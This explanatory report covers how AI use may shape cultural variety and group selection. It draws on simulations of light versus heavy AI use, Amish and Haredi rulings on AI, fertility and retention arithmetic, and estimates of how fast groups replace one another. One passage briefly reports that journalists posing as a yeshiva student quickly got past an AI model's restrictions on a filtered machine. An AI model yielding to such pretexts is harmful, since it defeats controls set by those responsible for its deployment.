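Differences last longer when each writer has a personalised AI that learns mainly from that writer. Thejaswi and colleagues measure personalisation with a number, ρ, which is 0 if the AI learns only from everybody's text and 1 if it learns only from its own user's. When everyone has the same conformity, the fraction of the original gap that survives is:

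(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ)

With a conformity of 0.5, the two groups' 60-point gap shrinks to 30 points if ρ is 0, and to 40 if ρ is 0.5. It doesn't shrink if ρ is 1, because each writer then gets their own style back. In simulations of 100 writers with varying levels of conformity, full personalisation left three times as much variety as no personalisation.

By the same reasoning, an AI built for one country or language might help keep that country's style different from others'.

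#### Conforming more than is good for everyone

People may choose to conform because readers and employers reward a familiar style. In another version of the model, with an AI that never changes, writers gain b from matching its style and θ from standing out from other writers, and they lose c by departing from their own style. If all writers have the same payoffs, and b is larger than θ, each will choose:

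λ = (b − θ) ÷ (b − θ + c)

The formula for the level that would be best for everyone has 2θ in place of θ, and the level is zero if b is less than 2θ. The two levels differ because writers don't take into account that their own distinctive style also helps others stand out. For example, if b is 3 and the other two parameters are 1, each writer chooses a conformity of 0.67, but all of them would be better off if everyone chose 0.5.

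Thejaswi and colleagues note that convergence can be useful when nobody cares much about standing out, since standard language is easier to understand. Their model covers only style, so two groups could come to phrase requests the same way and still disagree about what to request. It also leaves out what people learn from colleagues, friends and books. Nobody has yet measured people's conformity to AI over several years.

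### When lost variety slows improvement

Members of a group can write alike without becoming worse at anything. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a case where losing variety causes harm because people improve a skill by building on rare successes.

They compare three ways of working. Some people don't use AI. Light users ask it for advice but do the work themselves, like a student who asks for suggestions and then writes her own essay. Heavy users let AI produce most of the work. The simulation repeats three steps:

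1. Each of 1,000 people finds the most skilled person around and tries to copy their skill. Most learners fall short, but results vary, and a few learners do better than the person they copied.
2. AI changes how well this goes. It reduces the average error, α, so that most copies are better. It also reduces the spread of results, β, so that fewer people do exceptionally well or badly.
3. Each person meets somebody else at random and may switch to that person's way of using AI. They are more likely to switch if the other person is more skilled, which is a form of payoff-biased copying.

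Zhong and colleagues assume that light AI use reduces error by 20% and spread by 5%, while heavy use reduces both by 50%. When everybody can copy everybody else, heavy use replaces both light use and no AI, whatever mix the population starts with.

They also compared two separate populations, one in which 10% of people started as light users and another in which 10% started as heavy users. Skill was higher at first in the population with heavy users, but the one with light users overtook it after 18 rounds of learning.

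#### Why individuals and groups do best in different ways

The simulation draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. Two properties of this distribution explain the outcome. Compared with the person everyone copies, the average learner's skill changes by:

−α + 0.577β

The most skilled of 1,000 learners differs from that person by an average of:

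−α + 7.485β

The second number is the natural logarithm of 1,000 plus 0.577. Spread therefore matters about 13 times as much for a group's best learner as for its average learner, while error matters equally for both. The table applies these formulas to the simulation's starting values, an error of 1 and a spread of 0.5. It assumes that everyone in a group uses AI in the same way. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

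| Use of AI | Error (α) | Spread (β) | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Light | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | +1.37 |

An average learner who switches from no AI to heavy use gains 0.5 from smaller errors and loses 0.14 from the smaller spread. The best learner also gains 0.5 but loses 1.87. Everyone copies the best learner in the next round, so a group of heavy users improves only half as fast as the other two groups.

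In a mixed population, heavy users avoid this disadvantage because they can copy the best performers among everyone else, and they end up 0.17 above light users on average. With that lead, a heavy user who meets a light user has an 85% chance of being copied. Each light user who switches to heavy use benefits, but the switch leaves one fewer person who might have made the next advance.

By these formulas, light users would overtake heavy users in the second round if each population began with only AI users. The overtaking probably took 18 rounds in the simulation because 90% of each population began without AI, and exceptional performers kept appearing among those people until most of them had switched to AI.

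In the simulation, light use has almost no long-run advantage over using no AI. If light use reduced spread by 6% instead of 5%, a group of light users would improve slightly more slowly than a group without AI. The results are therefore a much stronger reason to avoid heavy use than to adopt light use.

### Can light use win between groups?

Zhong and colleagues then divided their 1,000 people into three groups. At the start, the first group had no AI users, the second had a few light users, and the third had a few heavy users. People learned the skill only from their own group, but they sometimes met outsiders and copied how those outsiders used AI. When 85% of meetings were within a person's own group (a group boundary of 0.85), light use spread to all three groups, but heavy use took over when there were no boundaries.

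This is cultural group selection through imitation. The group with light AI users eventually does better, and outsiders who meet its members copy how they work. A strong boundary gives the group enough time to do better before heavy AI use spreads into it.

The numbers printed for this simulation don't fit that explanation. In them, light and heavy use both reduce error by 20%, while light use reduces spread by 40% and heavy use by 50%. But the paper assumes that heavy use reduces error more, which is the only reason an individual would prefer it. With the printed numbers, light users do better on average (−0.63 against −0.66), and the best light users do better than the best heavy users, so light use should become more common even without boundaries. Heavy use won in the version without boundaries, so the numbers may be a misprint. But each version was run only once, so heavy use could also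 have won by chance.

In another set of runs, which does follow the assumption, light use reduces error by 20% and spread by 50%, and heavy use reduces them by 30% and 75%. Zhong and colleagues ran this simulation 100 times at each of several boundary strengths, and light use spread through the whole population only when the boundary was above about 0.9. At that level, nine in ten of a person's meetings are within their own group and the tenth is with anyone, including members of the same group, so only about one meeting in 15 is with an outsider. Few companies or cities are that closed, though some religious communities may be.

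In these runs, a group that kept AI out completely should do best. If learners start with the same error and spread as before, the best performer in a group of 333 improves by about 2.2 per round without AI, 0.8 with light use and 0.1 with heavy use. Abstainers probably lost because all three groups began with mostly non-users and improved at about the same rate. An abstainer who met an AI user would see somebody doing slightly better than average, and might copy them long before the benefits of abstaining appeared.

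The simulation also separates groups more strictly than it first appears to, because nobody can learn the skill itself from another group. In reality, a company full of heavy AI users can read its rivals' papers, take apart their products and hire their best people. It could then benefit from other groups' variety just as a heavy user benefits from more inventive colleagues, and groups of light users would lose much of their advantage.

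#### How realistic the assumptions are

Zhong and colleagues say that little direct evidence supports their simulation. They adapted it from a model that Joseph Henrich published in 2004, which researchers often cite but have rarely tested. Zhong and colleagues also treat AI's effects as fixed and assume everyone uses the same AI, whereas people can compare several models and developers can make their models more varied.

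They also mention that AI could speed up the learning itself. Going by the first table, heavy users would match light users if they completed twice as many rounds in the same time. The 40% time saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment would allow about 1.7 times as many rounds. The comparison is rough because learning a skill takes much more than writing a press release, but it suggests that speed could make up for much of the lost variety.

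Dong and Yakura's experiment tests part of the assumption about light and heavy use. Some writers got metaphors from GPT-4o, while others wrote their own and got its help only with explaining them. Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied them, but stayed nearly as varied as unaided ones when AI helped only with the explanation. Dong and Yakura see this as support for the distinction Zhong and colleagues draw. But when they measured metaphors and explanations together, variety fell in both groups. Light use seems to preserve variety only in the part of the work that people do themselves.

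AI ideas also helped weak metaphors more than strong ones, as expected if AI reduces spread. Among native English speakers, ratings for novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top. Among other writers, only about the bottom fifth improved. The experiment had only one round, so it can't show whether the loss of variety slows later progress.

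If Zhong and colleagues are right, two countries with the same adoption rate could have very different prospects, depending on how heavily their people use AI.

### When AI adds variety

In these models AI only affects how people copy one another, but AI can also discover things that people then learn. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment by Levin Brinkmann and others on a problem with a counterintuitive solution, which only 1 in 600 people found alone. The researchers placed three AI agents that had learned the solution in the first generation of a chain of learners. People copied the solution, and it survived four later generations that had no AI. The AI gave everyone a better example to copy, which in Zhong and colleagues' terms could be worth more than the lost variety.

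Youngblood and colleagues argue that people often confuse novelty with diversity. A story is novel if it differs from earlier ones, while a collection is diverse if its stories differ from one another. AI can increase novelty while reducing diversity. They also think the result depends on the mixture of people and machines, and on who learns from whom.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) found that mixed groups of people and AI eventually produced more varied stories than groups of either alone. They arranged writers in grids made up of only people, only copies of GPT-4o, or half of each. In each of 25 rounds, every writer chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. The AI-only grids began with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety, while the mixed grids gained it.

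The grids with only people had the least variety on average, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from how the stories began. Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone the same story, about a man named John whose cat is playing with his missing key. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o replaced them with dreams and the cosmos. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a different person planned each human story. People may therefore add more variety than AI when they start from their own ideas, but less when they rewrite someone else's.

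AI could also make up for sameness by producing more work. According to research that Youngblood and colleagues cite, authors used AI for more than half of the new books released in 2025. The number of new releases on Amazon roughly tripled. Average quality fell, but there were so many more books that the number of fairly good ones rose, and the estimated benefit to readers increased by about 7%.

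Making more attempts helps much less in Zhong and colleagues' model. Tripling the attempts of a group that uses AI heavily would raise its best result per round from 1.37 to only 1.65, and the group would need about 250 times as many attempts to match light users. This is because Zhong and colleagues assume that exceptional results become rapidly rarer the better they are. If great successes are more common than that, extra attempts would help more.

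The game of Go offers some evidence that boundaries between groups protect variety. Bret Beheim studied four centuries of recorded games and found that AI disrupted players' opening moves only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before strong Go programs existed, as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. Easier contact between players may have reduced variety more than AI did.

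None of these studies tests whether groups that keep more variety eventually do better. Shiiku and colleagues' experiment ran for more than 18 rounds, and its results don't fit the prediction very well. Creativity ratings rose over time in the grids with AI, including the AI-only grids, but not in the grids with only people. A short story may be a poor test, though, because a writer can produce a good one without building on the best of the previous round. A better test would use a skill that takes many rounds to develop, such as designing a machine or solving a hard puzzle. It would also let some groups copy one another freely while keeping others apart.

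## Communities that refuse or restrict AI

Some religious communities already keep outside ideas away from their children, and several of them have restricted AI. They may forgo some of the income that AI brings its users. Their share of the population could still grow, because they have far more children than other people and most of those children stay in the community.

The Amish and the Haredim are the best-documented communities that refuse or restrict AI. The Amish are North American Christians, known for driving horses and buggies, whose ancestors came from German-speaking Europe. The Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel or the north-eastern United States. Many are Hasidim, who belong to dynasties that each follow a hereditary leader called a rebbe.

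### Amish churches

Each Amish church district, rather than a central body, decides which technologies its members may use. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* counts 3,285 districts in North America, most with 20 to 40 households. According to the British magazine Prospect, elders consider how a device is likely to affect family, community and spiritual life, and they often try it out or find a compromise. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems recalls leaders telling her they feared that new technology would weaken people's sense of purpose.

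For *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI*, Erik German (2026) visited a church in Holmes County, Ohio, whose members have ruled out smartphones and social media but allow e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. People can use AI without a smartphone. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, Lewis Wengerd, who works for a concrete contractor, called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone to research an excavating machine.

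Most of the reported Amish uses of AI are for business, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking company employs about 30 people, says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John, a 19-year-old chicken salesman, likes that the internet stays at work, because it means he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.

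The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That would be under 5% of a settlement of about 40,000 people, many of them children. By comparison, 49% of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Yoder's figures are one expert's guesses, and Holmes County is among the more open Amish settlements.

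### Haredi rulings and filters

Haredi leaders have tried to ban a technology outright before. In May 2012 some 40,000 men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. The leaders wanted a total ban but settled for filters, and companies began selling "kosher" phones that filter the internet or have no browser. Online trade now supports many Haredi families, as Keene writes in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*

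In January 2026 more than a dozen senior rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a day of fasting against AI. One reason was that some AI services answer text messages and therefore work on a kosher phone. The rabbis also objected to AI itself, because they believe that effort is part of what makes Torah study holy and that getting a commentary at the push of a button defeats the purpose of studying. One rabbi feared that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot would cope less well with their families.

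Hasidic dynasties have different rules on AI. The rabbis of the Skver Hasidim banned it in 2023, the Jewish news agency JTA reported. In February 2026 the rabbis of Ger (or Gur) called AI "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) reports that they forbade open-ended conversation with AI, even for work, but allowed filtered tools that produce technical output.

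The Karlin-Stolin Hasidim allow adults to use AI briefly for information they need, according to Israel National News. Teenagers may not use it themselves, even with a parent in the room. If a teenager needs something from AI, the parents ask and pass on the answers they approve of.

Aaron Teitelbaum leads one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group (Tikvah 2026). In May 2026 he told his followers to avoid phones that come with AI apps (Byron 2026, *The Jewish Case Against AI*). By contrast, representatives of the Hasidic movement Chabad asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel in 2025 to build a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). Koppel says the chatbot is meant for study and should not replace a rabbi.

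These rulings are a poor guide to how many Haredim use AI. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it about Jewish law. The survey probably overrepresents people who are online most, so the real share may be much lower. In August 2026, an Israeli judge angered the religious party Shas by saying that many Haredim carry a kosher phone for show but use a smartphone, according to The Yeshiva World's *Arrogance*.

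Strict filters can also backfire. David, a 32-year-old Haredi man interviewed by Spiriton, said several of his friends removed their filters because they made AI too clumsy to use for work. His rabbis distinguish between going online to earn a living and going online to shop, but a man who has AI for bookkeeping can also use it to ask about God.

### Secular refusers

Many secular people avoid AI too, but few belong to a community that could pass the refusal on. Pew found that 51% of American adults never use chatbots, including 77% of those aged 65 and over and 34% of those under 30. Given this age gap, most non-users may simply have no use for a chatbot.

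In September 2026, New York City suspended generative AI use for nearly 600,000 pupils, about two thirds of its public school enrolment. Los Angeles also restricted its pupils' use (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). These rules apply in school, so pupils can still use chatbots at home.

The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the Lakewood rabbis' objections to AI resemble those that professors raise in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. But a professor who refuses to use AI has no say over what phone her daughter carries or whom she marries. Her refusal can spread if other people admire it, but it is unlikely to spread through large families.

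Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that much of humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier, as Harding reports in *Bill Gates Says Some Will Live 'Like The Amish'*. He was thinking of a world where machines do most of the work, so people could refuse AI without becoming poor.

### Fertility and retention

A community's growth depends on how many children its members have and on retention, the share of those children who stay as adults. Suppose a community makes up 10 people in every 1,000. Its women have six children each and other women have 1.6, which works out to three children per member and 0.8 per outsider. The 10 members have 30 children, and the 990 outsiders have 792. With 85% retention, 25.5 of the 30 stay and the rest join the outsiders. The community's share rises from 1% to 3.1% in one generation.

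The table continues this illustrative calculation. It assumes that leavers have as few children as other outsiders, and that nobody joins.

| Case | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% stay | 3.1% | 9.1% | 23% |
| 75% stay | 2.7% | 7.2% | 17% |
| 50% stay | 1.8% | 3.3% | 6% |
| 85% stay, but fertility falls from six to five and then four | 3.1% | 7.7% | 15% |

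With 85% retention, the community has 2.55 times as many members after one generation. The 10% gain in influence that earlier examples assumed for AI users is small by comparison, at least where influence depends on group size.

People who leave a community can also spread its culture. In the case where half the children leave, about 10% of the population after three generations would be leavers or their descendants, ignoring intermarriage, compared with the 6% who still belong. If leavers keep some of the values they grew up with, those values spread beyond the remaining members.

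The Amish roughly match the first row of the table. Amish women have 6.1 children on average and about 85% of people born Amish remain Amish, according to a Penn State interview with the demographer Cory Anderson. Only 154 outsiders joined over roughly a century. These figures mostly describe the years from 2002 to 2011, according to Amish America's *Study*. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Thiehoff and Anderson, 2025) found just over six children per woman in both church directories and an American government survey covering 2000 to 2021.

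Estimates for Israel's Haredim vary more. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* cites the Haredi Institute for Public Affairs, which estimates 1.26 million people and 6.1 children per woman. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates 1.45 million and 6.5, according to Israel National News. The two institutes presumably define Haredi differently. Retention is harder to measure because people can leave gradually without changing how they dress or where they live. In a Pew survey of Israel from 2014 and 2015, roughly nine in ten of those who grew up Haredi still described themselves that way. The survey predates chatbots and includes older people who decided whether to stay decades ago.

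### Hanson's forecast

The economist Robin Hanson expects groups like these to eventually outnumber the mainstream. Fertility is below replacement in most rich countries and falling in most others, so the mainstream population will eventually shrink, while groups that are both fertile and insular will keep doubling. High fertility is not enough by itself, because a group whose children absorb mainstream values will soon have small families too.

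*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, which discusses Hanson's essay "The Insular Fertile Future", reports that about 200 original Amish settlers had 5,000 descendants by 1920 and that there were 280,000 Amish by 2013. It also describes how people who want modern values to survive could found new subcultures that keep most of those values but have large families and firm boundaries.

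#### Fertility inside the groups

The forecast assumes that groups with high birth rates will keep them. Haredi fertility in Israel has fallen from about 7.3 to 6.2 children per woman in two decades, and All Israel News lists housing costs and women's education among the causes. At 85% retention, this decline slows growth as much as a drop in retention to about 72% would have if fertility had stayed at 7.3. Still, forecasters have overestimated the decline before. The Israel Democracy Institute once expected fertility to reach 5.5 in 2025 to 2029, according to JNS's *The future of Israel's haredi population*, and current estimates are well above that.

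Amish growth also seems to have slowed. The figures for 1920 and 2013 imply that the population doubled every 16 years. Elizabethtown College says it doubles about every 20, but its own counts since 2017 imply 22. At the 22-year rate, the Amish would need about 145 years to reach a tenth of the present population of the United States and Canada. In an analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), the demographer Lyman Stone links Amish fertility to that of other Americans because the two groups live in the same economy.

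Matthew Conrad studied directories covering 37,000 Amish households and found that the very strict Swartzentruber Amish had the most children, according to Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* If those children stay in the group, the Swartzentruber will make up a growing share of the Amish, and average Amish fertility could stop falling. Selection among the Amish would then favour people who refuse technology over those who call ChatGPT by phone.

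#### Dependence on everyone else

Some ways of relying on a large economy work only for a small group. Many Haredi men study instead of taking paid work, supported partly by the state and their wives' earnings. According to All Israel News, the Israel Democracy Institute expects that by 2050 Haredim will be 24.4% of Israelis and their share of those eligible for military service will have risen from 23.5% to 40%.

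*Haredim in Israel 2050* (Malach, Yakir and Portal, 2026) compares a future in which Haredi education and work continue as they are with one in which they converge with the rest of the country. It concludes that population change threatens tax revenue, productivity and the army unless policy changes. If taxpayers can no longer afford to support Haredim as they do now, more Haredim will have to take jobs, and those jobs may require AI. The Amish are less exposed to this pressure because they mostly support themselves, but they still sell to outsiders and buy land from them.

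AI could also make it easier for these communities to depend on government support. If machines produced most goods cheaply and governments shared out the proceeds, a family with eight children and no mainstream qualifications would lose little by staying apart. This would remove one of the main disadvantages of belonging to such a community.

#### Protection

Insular communities also depend on outsiders choosing to leave them alone. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, but a later court could overturn that ruling. The Moriori kept their peaceful customs until armed invaders arrived. Nothing comparable threatens the Amish, but a community with little wealth and no weapons has no way to enforce its rights if its neighbours become far more powerful.

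Amish families founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and one reason they give for moving is to find good farmland at a reasonable price. If AI made outsiders much richer, they could bid up the price of land without meaning the Amish any harm.

AI might also make a community's size less important. Hanson writes in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (Overcoming Bias) that digital minds could solve population decline if they fully substituted for people. A community would then gain little economic power from having more workers. Its members could still vote, so its influence would depend on how much elections still decided.

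### AI as a way out

AI gives people in closed communities a private way to ask forbidden questions. The news organisation Shomrim tested this on a strictly filtered machine at a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a Haredi city. Its testers got past the restrictions on an AI model in a few minutes. Posing as a yeshiva student, they then got arguments against the existence of God, contact details for joining the army and warnings about conversion therapy.

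Malki, 21, left an insular Hasidic community about a year before Spiriton interviewed her, and said she couldn't imagine having done so without AI. She already had internet access, but had been too afraid to contact the organisations that help people leave. She asked a chatbot about jobs, large families and how to tell her parents. A search engine could have given her much of the same information, but it couldn't have replied patiently to her particular worries late at night.

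Malki's case shows that AI can help someone leave, but not that more people are leaving. She was already thinking about leaving, and journalists are more likely to find her than a woman who asked a chatbot the same questions and stayed. Neither the Amish nor the Haredi figures yet cover enough people who reached adulthood after ChatGPT's release to reveal a change.

Experience with earlier media gives some reason to doubt a large effect. Stone assumed that about a quarter of Amish young people left in the twentieth century, compared with about 15% in Anderson's data, and Anderson thinks that even fewer have left recently. So retention seems to have risen while television, the internet and smartphones spread among their neighbours. But the Amish kept most of those technologies out of their homes. A chatbot is harder to keep out if people can call it from an ordinary telephone or need it for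 their business.

### AI as a wall

AI could help communities isolate themselves more easily and completely. Parents who want to shield their children from mainstream culture must now find suitable books, check films, vet friends and give up evenings to teach. Much of what they find is worse than the mainstream equivalent, because a small community has few good novelists and physics teachers. An AI model could write exciting novels that fit the community's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message on a child's phone.

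Many religious believers would rather change a chatbot than give up a belief it challenges. People who expect AI to spread secular values often assume instead that believers will follow the better argument once they hear it. A congregation could find out which influences cause young people to lose their faith and organise its schools to limit them. Members might be right to want this protection if AI also made advertising, videos and strangers online much more manipulative.

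Parts of this already exist in crude form. The Karlin-Stolin rule puts parents between their child and AI, and Chabad's chatbot draws on rabbinic texts. Surveillance is much less advanced. Nechemia Gottlieb founded the Technology Awareness Group, which filters devices for Haredim, and he admits that the group can't yet control AI effectively. In September 2026, a yeshiva in Jerusalem discovered that phones it had approved let students install almost any app, according to The Yeshiva World's *YESHIVA SHOCK*.

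Most of the failures involve filters added to someone else's product. A community that ran its own model on its own computers could control much more, and this gets easier each year as open models improve. It would still need members who can maintain the model, and those members would have to know the outside world fairly well.

Whether AI helps strict communities keep their members or makes it easier to leave probably depends on who gives it instructions. Models tend to support the values of the person they are working for, as Anthropic's study of Claude conversations found. A daughter who wants to leave can therefore get help from AI if she has a private account, but if her father sets up an AI tutor for her, it will tend to support his values. The father has an advantage because teenagers in strict communities have little money and little privacy. But he has to keep up his supervision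 every day for years, and one unsupervised phone may be enough for his daughter to get around it.

Researchers could use Amish church directories to measure whether AI draws people away. If it does, the share of young people joining the church in districts that allow the internet should be lower, relative to districts that don't, among those who turned 18 after 2023 than it was in the same districts ten years earlier.

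### AI companions and births among adopters

Communities with high birth rates increase their share of the population faster if everyone else has fewer children. Some people expect AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, to reduce births among their users, though no study has yet measured such an effect.

The closest evidence is about loneliness. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study didn't measure whether participants married, separated or had a child.

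Even a modest effect would matter over several generations. In the worked example, if AI companions reduced births outside the community by 5%, about as much as soap operas did in Brazil, the community's share of the population after three generations would be 26% instead of 23%. This assumes that members avoid the companions, which may not be true. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi in Israel, told Spiriton about a man who hadn't spoken to his wife for four months. The man said that she confided in a chatbot and no longer needed him.

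## How fast selection works compared with copying and catching up

Cultural selection can change a population only as fast as some groups gain on others, which is usually slow. AI could change values much faster by changing what its users believe. Any advantage its users have will shrink as other people start using it. Over a few decades, selection through AI adoption would probably change the share of people who hold a value by a few percentage points at most. A larger effect would need an enormous advantage, or an early lead that somebody used to set lasting rules.

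### Clans in New Guinea

The best-known estimate of how fast groups replace one another comes from New Guinea. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected ethnographers' records of the frequent wars between clans there. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that at such rates, a custom that helped groups succeed would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

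A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Suppose that 16.7% of the clans without a useful custom disappear each generation, that clans with it never do, and that surviving clans split to fill the empty places. The odds that a clan has the custom then rise by 20% per generation (1 ÷ 0.833). Spreading from 10% of clans to 90% requires the odds to grow 81-fold, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. It would take about 290 years at the highest extinction rate and 6,800 at the lowest. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that every clan that disappears does so because it lacks this custom.

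Most members of a defeated clan survived and joined other clans. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that cultural selection can still work because refugees tend to take up their hosts' customs. But they acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the wars favoured. The records therefore show how fast clans replaced one another but can't tell us how fast any custom spread.

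Clans also disappeared much faster than cultures. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared each generation and about 35% of men died in war, but the winners and losers spoke the same language. New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Turchin thinks mountains and thick forest kept wars there small, whereas on the open Eurasian steppe a few language families spread over thousands of kilometres.

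The same may be true of firms. AI might help one accountancy firm in Leeds drive another out of business, but the two firms' employees probably vote, worship and raise their children in much the same way.

Selection between peoples can be faster when a custom gives one of them a large military advantage. Richerson and colleagues describe Raymond Kelly's research on the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-herding peoples of what is now South Sudan. Nuer customs about marriage payments helped them maintain larger tribes, so they could field larger forces. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Nuer expanded rapidly by defeating the Dinka, many of whom became Nuer.

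Groups can also copy a successful neighbour without first losing a war. Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* presents a mathematical model in which imitation spreads helpful norms quickly between groups. Norms that began in different groups can also combine.

But norms are usually harder to copy than tools. A visitor can see that a neighbouring firm uses a chatbot and try one that afternoon. It is harder to see why the firm's staff trust one another, and one person alone can't try out a rule that works only when everyone follows it. AI should therefore usually spread between groups faster than the values of the groups that had it first.

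### How much groups differ

Selection between groups can change values only if the groups hold different ones. Researchers measure this difference with cultural F<sub>ST</sub>, a statistic adapted from genetics. It is the share of variation in people's survey answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups answer alike and 1 if a person's group fully predicts their answers.

If 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size hold some value, two people from the same group disagree about it 42% of the time, and two people drawn from the combined population disagree 50% of the time. The share of variation that lies between the groups is (50 − 42) ÷ 50, or 0.16.

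Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, calculated this share from World Values Survey answers collected in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014.

| Groups compared | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|
| Regions of the United States | 0.01 |
| United States and Canada | 0.026 |
| Regions of China | 0.05 |
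| Regions of the European Union | 0.09 |
| Regions of India | 0.11 |
| United States and China | 0.150 |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 |

A gap of 70% to 30% is therefore about as large as the average difference between Americans and Chinese people. A gap of 55% to 45% gives 0.01, about the difference between American regions. These comparisons are rough, partly because Muthukrishna and colleagues also print a formula that would double the figures for the two examples. They also merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important", which hides differences of degree.

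Values differ more between countries than between ethnic groups within a country. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, used hundreds of survey questions from 76 countries and found that only 1–2% of the variation in values lay between a country's ethnic groups, while about five times as much lay between countries. So if AI made one ethnic group richer than its neighbours, the country's values would usually change very little.

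Ethnic groups can still differ sharply on particular norms. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports a survey of 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya on 49 norms, including norms about cattle raiding and family life. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for a share of the variation ranging from 0.087 to 0.215, compared with 0.002 to 0.058 for differences between smaller divisions such as clans. Handley and Mathew chose norms that matter to herders, while Desmet and colleagues used questions about life in general, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

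Handley and Mathew also looked for signs that competition between groups had shaped these norms. They described situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger, and asked participants what that person should do. When the cultural difference between that person's group and the stranger's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that participants favoured cooperation nearly halved. This fits group selection, which should favour norms of cooperating with people who share one's culture.

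But one of the four peoples, the Rendille, favoured cooperation with the Samburu, a stronger neighbouring people, more than with another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have deliberately encouraged this. A decision by elders can change a norm much faster than selection can.

#### Customs that cost the individual

The share of variation between groups also affects whether selection can spread a custom that costs each person who follows it but helps the whole group. Light AI use works this way in Zhong and colleagues' simulation, because heavy users do better individually but hold back their group. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, start from a standard model in which following the custom costs a person c. Everyone in the group gains b, multiplied by the share of members who follow it. The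 custom spreads if:

b × F<sub>ST</sub> > c

Here F<sub>ST</sub> is the share of variation in the custom itself that lies between groups. The benefit must be about seven times the cost if F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.15, and 100 times if it is 0.01. A custom of using AI sparingly would therefore have little chance of spreading this way between American regions unless they differed much more on AI than they do on most subjects.

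The standard model assumes that a custom's drawbacks and benefits stay the same however many people follow it. Beheim and Bell show that when the drawbacks and benefits vary with the number of followers, larger differences between groups can sometimes make a helpful custom less likely to spread. For example, a team might work best if some members used AI and others checked the results. Putting all the AI users in one team and all the checkers in another would increase the difference between teams and make both worse.

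### Thirty years of selection

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the same two equal groups, in which 70% and 30% of people hold a value, and assumes that they adopt AI at the rates of the Global North (28.8%) and South (16.2%). It also assumes that each user's influence grows 1% a year faster than a non-user's, that adoption rates stay fixed, and that within each group users are as likely as non-users to hold the value.

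1. After 30 years, a user has 1.01³⁰, or 1.348, times the influence of a non-user.
2. The first group's influence is 0.288 × 1.348 + 0.712 = 1.100, and the second's is 0.162 × 1.348 + 0.838 = 1.056.
3. The weighted average is (1.100 × 70 + 1.056 × 30) ÷ (1.100 + 1.056), or 50.4%.

Thirty years of selection therefore raise the value's overall share by 0.4 percentage points. A typical national survey of 1,500 people couldn't detect such a small change.

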